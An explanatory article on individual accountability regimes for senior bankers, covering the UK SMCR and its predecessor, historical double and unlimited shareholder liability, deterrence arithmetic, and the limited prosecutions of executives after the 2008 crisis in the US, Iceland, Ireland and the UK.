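# Individual accountability regimes for senior financial managers

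## How responsibility is lost in a large financial firm, and how law assigns it to a person

An individual accountability regime assigns specific duties in a financial firm to named senior people, whom a regulator can sanction for neglecting those duties. Several countries adopted such regimes after the 2008 financial crisis. The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) has applied to banks since March 2016, and *When the music stops*, a comparison of six banking authorities by Walters, Zamil and Oliveira, describes similar regimes in Australia and Singapore. Under older rules, regulators dealt mostly with the bank as a whole. They told it how much capital to hold, inspected it and sometimes fined it. Many regulators could also act against individuals, but those in the UK rarely did so against the people at the top of large banks.

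At its peak, the rescue of UK banks during the financial crisis took £133 billion of public cash, yet very few senior bankers faced any penalty. In July 2012, after the discovery that bank staff had manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark for interest rates, Parliament appointed a group of MPs and peers, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, to examine standards in the industry. The commission concluded in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that an "accountability firewall" shielded senior executives from responsibility for misconduct by the staff below them. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) grew out of its recommendations.

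### Where the responsibility goes

A bank is a company, and the law treats a company as a separate person. It holds the licence, signs the contracts and owes the debts, and most financial rules bind it rather than its staff. Its owners have limited liability, so if the company cannot pay its debts, shareholders lose only the value of their shares. Directors and managers do not normally owe the company's debts either.

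For most businesses this works fairly well, because the people who lose money chose to invest it. Banks are different because a failed bank can cost taxpayers and the wider economy far more than its shareholders had at risk. The chairman of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the UK regulator until the FCA and PRA replaced it in 2013, made this argument in the foreword to the FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011). The government put £45.5 billion of capital into Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), and by December 2011 that stake was worth about £20 billion.

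Limited liability explains why managers do not pay for losses, but the way large firms take decisions better explains why regulators struggled to blame them for breaking rules. A big loan or a takeover passes through several committees and then the board, so each person can truthfully say that the decision was not theirs alone. The Commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects took part in the killing. Executives who could not point to a committee said they had not known what was happening. The Commission suspected that some of this ignorance was deliberate, since executives understood that nobody would punish them for what they could not see.

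Overlapping reporting lines also obscure who is responsible. In many international banks, an employee answers to one manager for a product and to another for a country or legal entity. Barings, a London bank that collapsed in 1995, used this arrangement, known as a matrix. Its trader Nick Leeson ran both the trading desk in Singapore and the back office that recorded the trades, and he hid his losses in secret accounts. He formally had several lines of supervision, but the matrix left responsibility for overseeing him ambiguous, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Barings appeared to be lending clients more than £300 million for trades against collateral of about £31 million, which should have raised questions. Yet no one at the bank accepted responsibility for Leeson, according to a statement to the House of Commons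 that July (Hansard 1995).

That leaves the firm to punish, and its owners bear any fine. Some may have bought their shares after the misconduct, and the managers who presided over it may have left. When the FCA fined Santander £107.8 million in December 2022 over its controls against financial crime, it fined no employee, as Ryder, Johnson and colleagues (2023) note in *Review of the senior managers & certification regime*. One argument for making shareholders pay something is that it gives them a reason to watch the managers. The Commission accepted this argument but also found that shareholders were badly placed to hold boards to account and had sometimes encouraged the risk-taking.

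The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) to Bank of Scotland, part of the failed group HBOS, described very serious misconduct in the bank's corporate lending and stated that a proportionate fine would be "very substantial". The FSA imposed no fine. The government had acquired about 43% of the bank's new parent in the rescue, so taxpayers, who had already paid for the consequences of the misconduct, would have borne much of the penalty.

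### The Approved Persons Regime

The UK did have a law that covered individuals, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Under the Act, a firm needed the FSA's approval before anyone could take up a "controlled function" such as director or chief executive. The FSA checked the candidate's honesty, competence and financial soundness. Approved persons had to follow a short set of principles. Three of these applied only to people with significant influence over the firm, who had to organise their part of the business so that it could be controlled, manage it with due skill, care and diligence, and take reasonable steps to make it comply with the rules.

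On paper, that looks close to what came later, but the guidance limited when the FSA would act. According to the barrister Andrew Green's review for the regulators, *Report into the FSA's enforcement actions following the failure of HBOS* (2015), the FSA would discipline an approved person only for "personal culpability", meaning conduct that was deliberate or that fell below a reasonable standard in all the circumstances. A serious failure in the area a manager ran was not enough, because the FSA had to prove personal fault. Until June 2010, it also had only two years from learning of the misconduct to issue a formal warning.

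The regime also left responsibilities vague. Investigators tended to start from a failure and work upwards through committees and chains of delegation. The Commission called the whole scheme "a complex and confused mess" and objected to its narrow coverage, which left many of the people involved in the LIBOR scandal beyond effective enforcement. Lord Turnbull, a member of the Commission, told the House of Lords that the regime had served only to control entry into senior posts, and had at times failed even at that (Parallel Parliament, *Banking*, 2013).

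The FSA investigated only one former senior manager at HBOS, Peter Cummings, the head of corporate lending. In September 2012 it fined him £500,000 and partially banned him from the industry. It sanctioned no one in top management at RBS. Its lawyers closely examined RBS's disastrous purchase of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The information that ABN AMRO supplied in April 2007 amounted to "two lever arch folders and a CD". The lawyers concluded that a case had minimal chances of success, because no code defined adequate checks and RBS had done roughly what other bidders do in contested takeovers.

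The FSA also lost its first attempt to penalise a senior manager for inadequate supervision rather than personal errors, according to Professional Adviser's *FSA loses supervision test case*. It sought £100,000 from John Pottage, who had run the UK wealth management arm of the Swiss bank UBS, but a tribunal cleared him in April 2012 after finding that he had taken steps to strengthen the firm's controls. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn observed that the most visible official censure of Fred Goodwin of RBS and James Crosby of HBOS was the loss of their knighthoods.

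Some of this was clearly the law's fault. Green accepted that the scheme was poorly suited to the failure of a large bank, where strategy often came from collective decisions made over years. But he also found that the threshold for opening an investigation was low and that the FSA had not properly considered investigating anyone at HBOS except Cummings. It later declined to investigate the former chief executive, Andy Hornby, even though it believed the legal test for doing so was met. In its report on RBS, it had written of needing "conclusive evidence", although the law required only that misconduct be more likely than not.

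Black and Kershaw, two law professors at the London School of Economics, argued in *Sanctions for Bank Directors* (2013) that the FSA's reluctance probably had causes other than weak powers or unclear rules. Even the Commission saw no need for new kinds of civil penalty, because regulators already had the power to impose very large fines and permanent bans and hardly ever used it. A written allocation of duties would help identify who was responsible, but it would not by itself make a regulator open a case.

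### Fault, proof and who imposes the sanction

Any rule that holds a person liable must specify how much fault it requires. Strict liability requires none, so a director could be liable simply because the bank failed. Negligence means conduct below what a reasonable person in that job would have done, whatever the person intended. Recklessness means knowingly running an unjustified risk. Intent means the person set out to do the prohibited thing. Cummings is an example of liability for negligence. The FSA fined him for a lack of due skill, care and diligence and, according to Family Wealth Report's *FSA Issues Record Fine On Senior Bank Executive For Management Failures*, accepted that he had not acted deliberately or recklessly.

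Writing about proposals for a new criminal offence, Black and Kershaw gave reasons to doubt that a lower threshold for liability would deter managers more. Strict liability would frighten managers if courts enforced it harshly, but the penalties for strict liability offences in health and safety and environmental law have often been negligible. Negligence compares a manager with other managers, so if the whole industry is behaving badly, nobody falls below the standard. Much the same difficulty arose with the RBS takeover. A negligence offence might also scare cautious people away from bank boards and leave the seats to those who like risk. Recklessness fits a serious crime better but is very hard to prove, especially where the bank had risk systems and its strategy made sense for shareholders. Black and Kershaw expected a recklessness offence to have a modest effect at best.

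Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil and regulatory cases are decided on the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. The accuser normally carries the burden of proof. The Commission wanted to reverse this burden for senior bankers in certain cases. Once a regulator had successfully taken action against the bank, the executive responsible for the area where the failing occurred would have to show that he or she had taken all reasonable steps to prevent it.

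The possible penalties also depend on who imposes them. Only a court can send someone to prison. A regulator can usually ban people or force their removal, and in the UK it can also fine them, though the person can take the case to a tribunal. Three of the six authorities in the comparison by Walters, Zamil and Oliveira cannot fine individuals directly. An employer can dismiss a manager or withhold a bonus without a finding that anyone broke the law, if the contract allows it.

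### When a sanction deters

The basic calculation is simple. A sanction deters an act if the chance of suffering it, multiplied by what it would cost the person, exceeds what the person gains from the act:

chance of sanction × personal cost > personal gain

Black and Kershaw split the chance that misconduct is punished into three probabilities: that someone detects it, that the authorities then bring a case, and that the case succeeds. The overall chance is the product of the three, so one low probability is enough to ruin the deterrent.

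A hypothetical head of lending can earn an extra £300,000 bonus by letting her division grow faster than its controls can handle. If the chance of detection is 50%, the chance of a case after detection is 50%, and the chance that the case succeeds is 80%, her overall chance of a sanction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%. If the sanction is a £500,000 fine plus a ban that costs her £1.2 million in earnings, its expected cost is 20% of £1.7 million, or £340,000. She also has a 25% chance of facing a case, which would cost her £400,000 in legal fees whether she wins or loses, so this adds £100,000 to the expected cost. The total of £440,000 exceeds her bonus, so a manager who thought only about money would hold back.

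If someone else pays the manager's lawyers, her expected cost drops to £340,000. Companies commonly buy directors' and officers' insurance, which covers legal costs and some liabilities of senior staff, and many also promise an indemnity, under which the company itself reimburses them. A well-funded defence may also lower the chance that the regulator wins, or that it brings a case at all. Black and Kershaw pointed out that the legal costs in the Pottage case far exceeded the fine in dispute.

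Delay weakens the deterrent further. Almost four years passed between the failure of HBOS and the final notice against Cummings. If our manager discounts future losses at 8% a year, a four-year wait reduces the £340,000 loss to about £250,000, and the bonus is worth taking. If insurance or an indemnity also covers the fine, the figure falls to about £176,000, which is why some regulators restrict such cover. Delay can also reduce the loss itself because, as the Commission noted, a banker may continue lucrative work for several more years and be close to retirement when the ban arrives.

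These figures make the old regime look stronger than it was. If the chance of a case after detection is 10% instead of 50%, the expected cost, with no insurance and no delay, falls to £88,000. On this view, the accountability firewall worked mainly by lowering the probability of a successful case, which larger fines do little to change. Committees and tangled reporting lines made a case less likely to start, and managers' ignorance made it less likely to succeed.

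Real people do not calculate like this. One conspicuous prison sentence might lead executives to overestimate their own risk, but Black and Kershaw observed that Bernard Madoff's fraud and much of the conduct behind the crisis continued after the Enron and WorldCom sentences. They also thought that the leaders of a failed bank would struggle to find work in banking again even without a ban. If so, a ban adds less to the personal consequences of failure than it appears to.

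Lawmakers have tried several ways to change personal incentives, and each puts something different at risk. Double liability puts personal wealth at risk, since shareholders of a failed bank could lose their shares and also owe up to the shares' face value. Criminal prosecution can lead to prison. Officer certification requires a chief executive or finance chief to sign a statement that the company's reports and controls are sound, and signing falsely can lead to prison as well as a fine. Regimes such as the SMCR, which record each senior manager's responsibilities in writing, mainly put careers at risk, though UK regulators can also impose fines. Pay rules use deferral (paying part of a bonus years later), malus (cutting or cancelling that part before payment) and clawback (reclaiming money already received).

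## When bankers paid for losses from their own wealth

For much of the nineteenth century, the owners of a failed bank could lose far more than the value of their shares. The law usually gave owners who ran the bank the same liability as owners who knew almost nothing about it. So most of the historical evidence concerns penalties on owners, and it is relevant to managers mainly because they often owned a large part of the bank.

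### Partnerships, joint-stock banks and double liability

In the simplest arrangement, a partnership, a few people put up the money, ran the bank together and owed its debts without limit. If the bank could not repay its depositors, the partners had to repay them from their own savings and property. Everyone who might have to pay also had a say in the lending and could inspect the books. But Goodhart and Postel-Vinay (2024) explain in *The City of Glasgow Bank failure and the case for liability reform* that a partnership could not take on many more partners without having too many people in charge. Small banks had little capital and a narrow range of borrowers, which made them more likely to fail.

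Scottish bankers got around this with the joint-stock bank, which sold shares to a large number of people and left a few directors in control. England adopted the model in 1826. Shareholders still had unlimited liability, even though most of them could do little more than vote for directors once a year. When such a bank failed, liquidators worked out the shortfall and demanded a sum on each share, known as a call. If some shareholders could not pay, the liquidators made another call on the rest. In England, shareholders who sold their shares stayed liable for up to three years. Directors could block a sale to someone too poor to meet a call.

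Deposits were not insured at the time, so banks used their shareholders' wealth to win depositors' trust. Button, Knott and colleagues report in *Desperate adventurers and men of straw* that 141 British banks had unlimited liability in 1849 and five had limited liability. Banks could generally choose limited liability from 1858, but 89 still had unlimited liability in 1869.

The United States capped what shareholders owed. Congress imposed double liability on national (federally chartered) banks in 1864, and many states had similar rules for the banks they chartered. A receiver took over a failed national bank and sold its assets, and if the proceeds did not cover its debts, the receiver charged shareholders an assessment of up to the face value of their shares (Tufts and Tufts, 2021, *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks*).

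Suppose an investor holds shares with a face value of $1,000 in a bank whose shares have a total face value of $100,000. The bank fails, and its assets fetch $60,000 less than it owes. An assessment of 60% would cover the gap, so she owes $600. If the gap is $250,000, the receiver can charge her the full face value of $1,000, and the depositors bear whatever the assessment does not cover. Including what she paid for the shares, she then loses $2,000 if she bought them at face value and $2,500 if she paid $1,500 for them. Under unlimited liability, she would have owed $2,500 of the $250,000 gap on top of losing her shares, and more if other shareholders could not pay.

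Courts had to deal with the many ways shareholders tried to avoid paying. A shareholder who also had a deposit at the bank could not subtract it from the assessment. She had to pay in full and then claim her deposit alongside the other depositors. Some insiders "sold" shares to associates who had no money, with an understanding that the insiders would remain the real owners. Investors who owned bank shares through a holding company were still liable, because the assessment passed through to the company's own shareholders.

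Receivers of failed national banks collected only $95 million of the $181 million they charged shareholders under double liability, or 52%. This money made up 16% of all payments to depositors and other unsecured creditors, who recovered 63% of their claims overall. Double liability may have done more good before a bank failed. Managers often owned many of the shares and knew the bank's condition best, so they had a reason to close a weak bank while it could still repay everyone. Of the 14,394 national banks that the regulator chartered up to 1937, 5,907 closed voluntarily. Some researchers take this as evidence that double liability worked very well, but banks also close for other reasons, such as a sale to a competitor.

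### The City of Glasgow Bank

In June 1878 the City of Glasgow Bank, which had 133 branches, reported equity of about £1.5 million and a healthy dividend. By September, investors had heard rumours and would not finance more of its debt. The bank asked other Scottish banks for help, but they insisted on an examination of its accounts and then refused. Three quarters of its loans were to four borrowers, and false accounts had concealed the losses. When the bank closed in October, it owed £5.2 million more than its assets were worth.

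In November, the liquidators called for £500 on each £100 share, more than four times a teacher's annual earnings. Only a third of the shareholders could pay this in full, so in April 1879 the liquidators called for another £2,250 per share. Together, the two calls came to 27.5 times the face value of the shares. Depositors got all their money back, but only 254 of the 1,819 shareholders, about one in seven, were still solvent afterwards, according to Goodhart and Postel-Vinay.

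One shareholder was another bank, the small Caledonian Bank, which had accepted £400 of the shares as security for a loan to a whisky distillery and had become their registered owner. Caledonian's own shareholders became alarmed and began to sell their shares. The Glasgow liquidators worried that the buyers would be poorer people who couldn't support Caledonian, so they forced it to stop trading. It reopened in June 1879, and its final bill for the Glasgow shares was only £11,000.

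A court convicted seven men who had run the City of Glasgow Bank. The manager, Robert Stronach, and a director, Lewis Potter, received 18 months in prison for falsifying the balance sheets. Five other directors received eight months for publishing balance sheets they knew were false.

All seven directors had unlimited liability and had to own at least £900 of shares each, yet this had not stopped them. Goodhart and Postel-Vinay suggest that some of them had little left to lose. Four were in debt to the bank, including William Taylor, who owed it £73,460. Three had sold shares in the years before the failure, including two who sold most of their holdings. A banker close to ruin may prefer to keep lending and hope for a recovery, since bigger losses will cost him nothing extra. This explanation is plausible, but nobody knows how much personal wealth the directors had.

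The public mostly felt sorry for the shareholders, who had known nothing of the bad loans. The Companies Act 1879 therefore offered banks a compromise called reserve liability, under which shareholders of a failed bank owed a fixed amount beyond their investment. The Act also required external audits. By 1889, only two British banks still had unlimited liability, and 77 had reserve liability. As deposits grew, the share covered by shareholders' money, including what banks could still demand from them, fell from about 70% in 1885 to 15% in 1921.

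Joseph McKenna, an MP, proposed that Parliament limit the liability of ordinary shareholders but keep directors' liability unlimited until a year after they left the board. The Chancellor, Stafford Northcote, rejected the idea because he thought it would discourage good candidates from becoming directors. Goodhart and Postel-Vinay doubt this, since banks with unlimited liability had found capable directors for decades. When a royal commission asked for opinions on limited liability in 1854, bank executives were more likely to oppose it than lawyers, academics and MPs were.

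### Did liability make banks safer?

Owners who must pay for losses have a reason to avoid risky loans. But depositors who expect the owners to pay have less reason to watch the bank, and they may let it borrow more. Making owners pay could therefore raise or lower the overall risk.

The study closest to the modern question is *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), which looked at bank managers in New England between 1867 and 1880. By tradition, a husband there controlled his wife's property, and his creditors could take it. New laws protected the property of women who married after they came into force, so two bankers in the same state could face different losses if their banks failed, depending on when they had married. Banks whose managers had married after a law took effect borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans and were slower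 to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Bankers who married later may have been younger and less experienced, but the effects were strongest among those whose liability had fallen the most, which is harder to explain by age.

Studies of double liability compare banks in states with different rules. In *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking*, Esty (1998) used data from 1900 to 1915 on 84 publicly traded banks in California, Illinois and Missouri. Banks under stricter liability rules held a smaller proportion of risky assets, and their assets and shares fluctuated less in value. They were also less likely to move into risky assets when their net worth fell, which is when the temptation to gamble is greatest.

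Grossman's *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (2001) covers a longer period, 1892 to 1930, but uses state totals instead of data on individual banks. States with double liability had fewer bank failures in normal times but more during banking crises, especially in 1930.

*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) used records of about 4,200 state-chartered banks from the Great Depression to compare banks of similar size in neighbouring states within the same Federal Reserve district. Banks with ordinary limited liability were 29% more likely than those with double liability to get into trouble, defined as closing (even temporarily), being taken over or having to raise emergency capital. They were 20% more likely to close for good and 69% more likely to be taken over. The result held when the study used national banks, which had double liability everywhere,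 to account for local economic conditions.

This careful matching makes the study more convincing than Grossman's state totals for the Depression. Shareholders paid assessments only after a bank had failed, so the money could not have prevented the failure. The difference must have come from how people behaved, though it is less clear whose behaviour mattered. In 1928, the two groups of banks had similar levels of debt and cash, so the limited-liability banks may have made worse loans or taken bigger gambles once losses began. Or their depositors may have been quicker to withdraw their money.

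Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018) found in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* that double liability made runs less likely before the Depression but did not reduce bank risk. They argue that depositors felt protected and paid less attention to what the bank was doing, which gave shareholders less reason to limit risk. Aldunate and colleagues reply that depositors may have left the limited-liability banks because those banks were in worse condition.

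Other results are mixed too. Mitchener and Richardson's *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking?* (2013) found that double liability and similar rules reduced risk-taking. Charles Calomiris and Berry Wilson found the opposite among about 40 New York City banks between 1929 and 1933, where assets were less volatile under limited liability. Goodspeed's *Liability Insurance, Extended Liability, Branching, and Financial Stability* notes that the legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller found that banks with double liability had more debt relative to their capital. That could mean owners took more risk, or that depositors were willing to lend more because they had better protection. Macey and Miller thought that double liability had worked well.

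The studies of individual banks suggest that personal liability usually made banks more careful, though their findings differ on how much. They are weaker evidence about a modern executive who owns only a tiny part of the bank, because directors and managers of American banks in this period typically held large stakes. A charge on shareholders therefore fell heavily on the people making the decisions.

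### When investment banks stopped being partnerships

Partnerships lasted much longer on Wall Street. Salomon Brothers, a bond-trading firm, gave up its partnership in 1981 when the commodities company Phibro bought it. Goldman Sachs kept unlimited liability until 1999, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability*, and then sold shares to the public. After the 2008 crisis, critics such as Michael Lewis, a writer and former Salomon bond salesman, argued that partners would never have taken such large risks with their own money.

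The New England results make this plausible, since bankers there took more risk when they had less to lose. Going public also brought in outside capital, which let a firm hold much larger positions than its partners could have financed. But the timing of the conversions is weak evidence, because a firm that already wanted to trade on a larger scale had good reason to seek outside shareholders. The appetite for risk may therefore have come before the conversion. Markets and regulation also changed greatly between 1981 and 2008. Nineteenth-century New England had bankers with and without the extra protection at the same time, but by 2008 no large Wall Street partnership remained for comparison. The conversions probably removed one restraint on risk, but we cannot tell from the history of two firms how much difference this made.

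### Why double liability ended, and the case for bringing it back

Double liability became unpopular during the Depression. Receivers demanded money from shareholders who were already in financial trouble, many of whom had played no part in running the bank. Double liability had also failed to cover depositors' losses in full. Federal deposit insurance protected them more reliably, and the Banking Act of 1933 allowed national banks to issue shares without double liability. A second Act in 1935 let them end it for existing shares from July 1937. Macey and Miller called this a mistake, because deposit insurance protects depositors without making owners any more careful.

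Some modern proposals would restore owners' liability. The Heritage Foundation paper discusses extended liability for shareholders who can vote, while those without a vote could lose only their investment. This would put more of the risk on people with some control, but a small investor with a vote at a large bank still has very little influence over its loans.

Others would impose extra liability only on insiders. Goodhart and Lastra, in *Equity finance*, propose two classes of shareholder, with ordinary investors keeping limited liability and senior managers facing a multiple of it. Goodhart and Postel-Vinay suggest that a chief executive might have triple liability and other senior insiders double. They would base the amount on what each person had earned over the years, because a multiple of a small shareholding would not deter anyone. In *The case for tiered liability* (2026), they argue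 that Parliament could and should have taken this approach in 1879.

Northcote's worry about recruitment is more justified today than it was then. Unlimited liability once helped a bank attract depositors, but insured depositors do not need that reassurance, and talented managers can choose jobs in industries without such liability. Goodhart and Postel-Vinay propose paying insiders more in good years to make up for this. That might help, but it could also reward the risk-taking that liability is supposed to discourage if the extra pay depends on profits.

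Fairness is another difficulty, since a bank can fail because of a natural disaster or because the board ignored the one manager who saw the problem. The proposal would let an insider record an objection with the regulator, and a special court would hear appeals when the cause of the failure lay outside the banking system. Letting insiders record objections could backfire if managers sent routine warnings just to protect themselves.

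*Sanctioning Negligent Bankers* (Logue, Thomas and Zhang, 2026), written after Silicon Valley Bank and others failed in 2023, proposes making American bank executives pay only if they were at fault. An executive whose negligence materially increased the likelihood of a bank's collapse would owe a civil penalty equal to five years' total pay, and up to three times that for gross negligence or crime. Someone earning $2 million a year would owe $10 million, or up to $30 million in the worst cases. Insurance could not cover the penalty. It would apply at all American banks, not only the roughly 14% with publicly traded shares.

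A fault requirement protects executives who were careful but unlucky, but someone must investigate and prove negligence. Double liability avoided this because a receiver only had to show that the bank could not pay its debts and who owned its shares. The US deposit insurer can already fine executives for gross negligence, but Logue and colleagues say it has not used this power in a way that would deter others. Under their plan, certain events would start the process automatically, so officials would have less freedom to do nothing.

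## Why so few executives were prosecuted after 2008

An insurer can pay a manager's fine and an employer can pay the legal bills, but the manager must serve a prison sentence personally. After the 2008 crisis, courts sent dozens of bankers to prison, most of them in Iceland. In *Why Have No High-Level Executives Been Prosecuted?* (2014), the federal judge Jed Rakoff pointed out that five years after the crisis, American prosecutors had not convicted any high-level executive over it.

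### The United States

Kareem Serageldin of Credit Suisse was the only Wall Street executive who went to prison for his part in the crisis, according to Jesse Eisinger in ProPublica's *The Rise of Corporate Impunity*. Serageldin ran a trading group of about 70 people, several levels below the top of the bank. In 2007 some of his traders avoided writing down their mortgage-backed bonds, and one of them got a friend at a small bank to confirm the inflated prices. Serageldin realised the prices were too high and said nothing. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced in November 2013 to 30 months in prison. Prosecutors had at first implied a conspiracy to hide $540 million of losses, but Credit Suisse calculated the misstatement at $37 million. The judge thought other bankers had behaved far worse.

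Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn lost the first criminal case of the crisis. They accused two hedge fund managers at the investment bank Bear Stearns of misleading investors, but rushed to trial and were not ready for emails that helped the defence. The jury acquitted both men in November 2009. A former prosecutor told the journalist Jesse Eisinger that the verdict "put a chill" on other investigations.

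Angelo Mozilo, who led the mortgage lender Countrywide, never faced a criminal charge. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can sue but cannot prosecute, accused him and two colleagues in June 2009 of misrepresenting the quality of the company's mortgage-backed securities. Four days before the trial, Mozilo agreed to pay $67.5 million without admitting or denying the allegations, as Rakoff recounted in an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books. Countrywide covered $20 million of this under an indemnity. Prosecutors in Los Angeles dropped their investigation of Mozilo in February 2011.

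Prosecutors had convicted senior executives after earlier scandals. After hundreds of savings-and-loan associations (local mortgage lenders) failed in the 1980s, the authorities prosecuted 1,100 people, by Eisinger's count. Rakoff put the number of successful prosecutions at more than 800, including that of Charles Keating, who had controlled one of the largest failed lenders. The chief executives of Enron and WorldCom also went to prison for the accounting frauds that came to light in 2001 and 2002.

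The comparison with the savings-and-loan crisis is a little unfair to the later prosecutors. Many savings-and-loans were small enough for the boss to approve individual loans, which made it easier for investigators to connect him to the fraud. Some senior figures were also convicted after 2008. Lee Farkas, chairman of the mortgage lender Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, was sentenced to 30 years in prison in 2011 for a $2.9 billion fraud that helped bring down Colonial Bank. Rakoff's observation does hold for the large Wall Street firms, where the contrast with the past is still striking.

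### Iceland and Ireland

Iceland's three main banks collapsed within about a week in October 2008. Early the next year, its parliament created a special prosecutor's office to look for crimes behind the failures. Between 2010 and 2012, the office had about 100 staff and almost 200 cases (Gunnlaugsson, 2019). By October 2018, courts had sentenced 31 people to a combined 99 years in prison, with six cases still on appeal (*Iceland seeks closure 10 years after financial crash*, The Christian Science Monitor).

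Iceland convicted some of the executives who had run its banks. In one case, a court sentenced Kaupthing's chief executive, its chairman, the head of its Luxembourg arm and its second-largest shareholder to between four and five and a half years each, RTÉ reported. The chief executive, Hreidar Mar Sigurdsson, received seven years in total over four cases. In another case, Iceland's Supreme Court found all nine defendants guilty of manipulating the market in Kaupthing's shares, according to The Independent's *Iceland to sentence ninth banker found guilty of market manipulation*. A lower court had convicted seven of them.

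A case from Glitnir, another of the three banks, illustrates what prosecutors had to prove. In November 2007 the bank lent about €44 million to a company owned by one of its own employees to buy Glitnir shares, and promised to bear any loss if the shares fell. The purchase made demand for the shares look stronger than it was. Nobody had obtained the committee approval that the loan required, and the borrower put up no security. Investigators had emails and recorded phone calls from the time. Iceland's Supreme Court sentenced the executive involved to three years and the employee to four.

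In *Case of Jóhannes Baldursson and Birkir Kristinsson v. Iceland* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights later found that Iceland's Supreme Court had denied the convicted executive a fair hearing by never answering his specific challenge to the credibility of a key witness. Three of the five Supreme Court judges had themselves lost money on bank shares or funds, but the European court did not think this was good reason to doubt their impartiality.

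Ireland convicted fewer people, though they too were senior. In 2008 Anglo Irish Bank and another lender, Irish Life and Permanent, moved money between them so that it returned to Anglo Irish labelled as customer deposits, which investors regard as more reliable than loans from other banks. The scheme made Anglo Irish look €7.2 billion better funded than it was. After a 74-day trial, a judge jailed Denis Casey, the former chief executive of Irish Life and Permanent, and two former Anglo Irish executives, John Bowe and Willie McAteer, according to JURIST's *Three Ireland senior bankers sentenced to prison for fraud* (2016). Anglo Irish's chief executive, David Drumm, was sentenced to six years in 2018 for his part in the scheme.

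Prosecutors twice failed to convict the bank's chairman, Seán FitzPatrick. His second trial collapsed in 2017, after it emerged that investigators had coached witnesses and that one investigator had shredded documents. McAteer had been convicted of illegal lending earlier, in 2014. The judge in that case gave him community service rather than prison because the Irish regulator had led him "into error and illegality", according to Fortune's *Ireland jails three top bankers* (2016).

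### The United Kingdom

British courts convicted no top executive of a large bank over its conduct in the crisis. Scottish prosecutors investigated RBS but announced in 2016 that they did not have enough evidence to charge the bank or its directors.

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex fraud in most of the UK, came closest to convicting senior bank executives in its case against Barclays. In 2008 the bank avoided a government rescue by raising billions of pounds from investors, including Qatar. The SFO alleged that executives had hidden £322 million of extra fees to Qatar by calling them payments for advice. In 2017 it charged the bank and four former executives, including John Varley, who was chief executive at the time of the deals. The courts threw out the charges against the bank in 2018. A judge ended Varley's trial in 2019 because the evidence against him was too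 weak to put to a jury. In February 2020 a jury acquitted the other three, Roger Jenkins, Thomas Kalaris and Richard Boath. The defendants had argued that the agreements were genuine and that the bank's lawyers had approved them.

The people British prosecutors did convict were usually much less senior. None of the 22 defendants the FCA convicted between 2016/17 and 2020/21 held a senior manager function, and most were not authorised by the regulator. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption examined SFO cases in which 20 companies had paid £2.1 billion through convictions or settlements. Courts convicted 18 individuals in those cases, and the group counted only one as a senior executive of a large firm, according to City AM's *UK agencies failing to punish top execs for corporate misconduct, report warns*.

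The largest group of bankers convicted in Britain had worked on or around trading desks. The SFO's investigation of LIBOR and its euro equivalent, EURIBOR, led to nine convictions and 11 acquittals, according to ABC News' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026). Most of those convictions have since been quashed.

LIBOR was an average of the rates at which large banks thought they could borrow. Each bank's estimate was partly a matter of opinion. A bank might honestly think it could borrow at anything from 3.00% to 3.05%, and a trader whose positions would gain from a low LIBOR might ask the colleague who submitted the figure to choose 3.00%. Tom Hayes, a former trader at UBS and Citigroup, admitted making such requests but denied asking for figures that the submitters did not believe. The trial judge told the jury that if anyone had taken trading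 profits into account, the figure could not be an honest answer. The jury convicted Hayes in 2015, and he served five and a half years.

The UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo, of Barclays, in July 2025 in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025). It held that the jury should have decided whether the submitted rates reflected a genuine opinion. The Court of Appeal quashed five more convictions on 7 October 2026, after the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC, 2026) found that nothing distinguished those cases from the first two. Two days later it quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty, bringing the total to eight of the nine convictions (Harris-Davison, *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*, 2026).

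The Supreme Court thought there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes, and it did not find him innocent. The SFO nevertheless decided not to seek a retrial. According to the CCRC's *Supreme Court quashes City traders' fraud convictions*, Hayes and Palombo had also complained that prosecutors pursued them for normal commercial practices to appease public anger. The court did not settle that complaint, because its reasons concerned the directions to the juries.

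The appeals provide very little information about executives. The five men cleared on 7 October were traders or people who submitted the rates, and none of the nine ran a bank. Their cases were about helping traders make money. During the crisis, some banks also submitted artificially low rates to look healthier than they were, which mattered much more to the people in charge. The ruling concerned what a jury should hear about traders' requests, so it doesn't show who knew about the artificially low rates. After the ruling, Britain has almost no convictions from its biggest criminal investigation of the banks, even at junior levels.

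### Had the executives committed crimes?

Prosecutors may have brought few cases because there were few crimes, as the corporate lawyer Marty Robins argued in a letter to The New York Review of Books. In his view, managing a bank terribly is not a civil wrong, much less a crime, if managers follow the proper procedures and disclose the risks to investors. He noted that Rakoff had not identified any law that executives had broken. Some federal prosecutors similarly told Eisinger that much of the bankers' behaviour had been reckless but not criminal.

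Rakoff replied that he had no opinion on whether any particular executive was guilty. But he said the law clearly prohibited lying about mortgage-backed securities, and he listed several federal fraud statutes that cover it. A government commission's report on the causes of the crisis had used variants of "fraud" 157 times. Rakoff wondered why the Justice Department had not brought a criminal case alongside the SEC's lawsuit against Mozilo.

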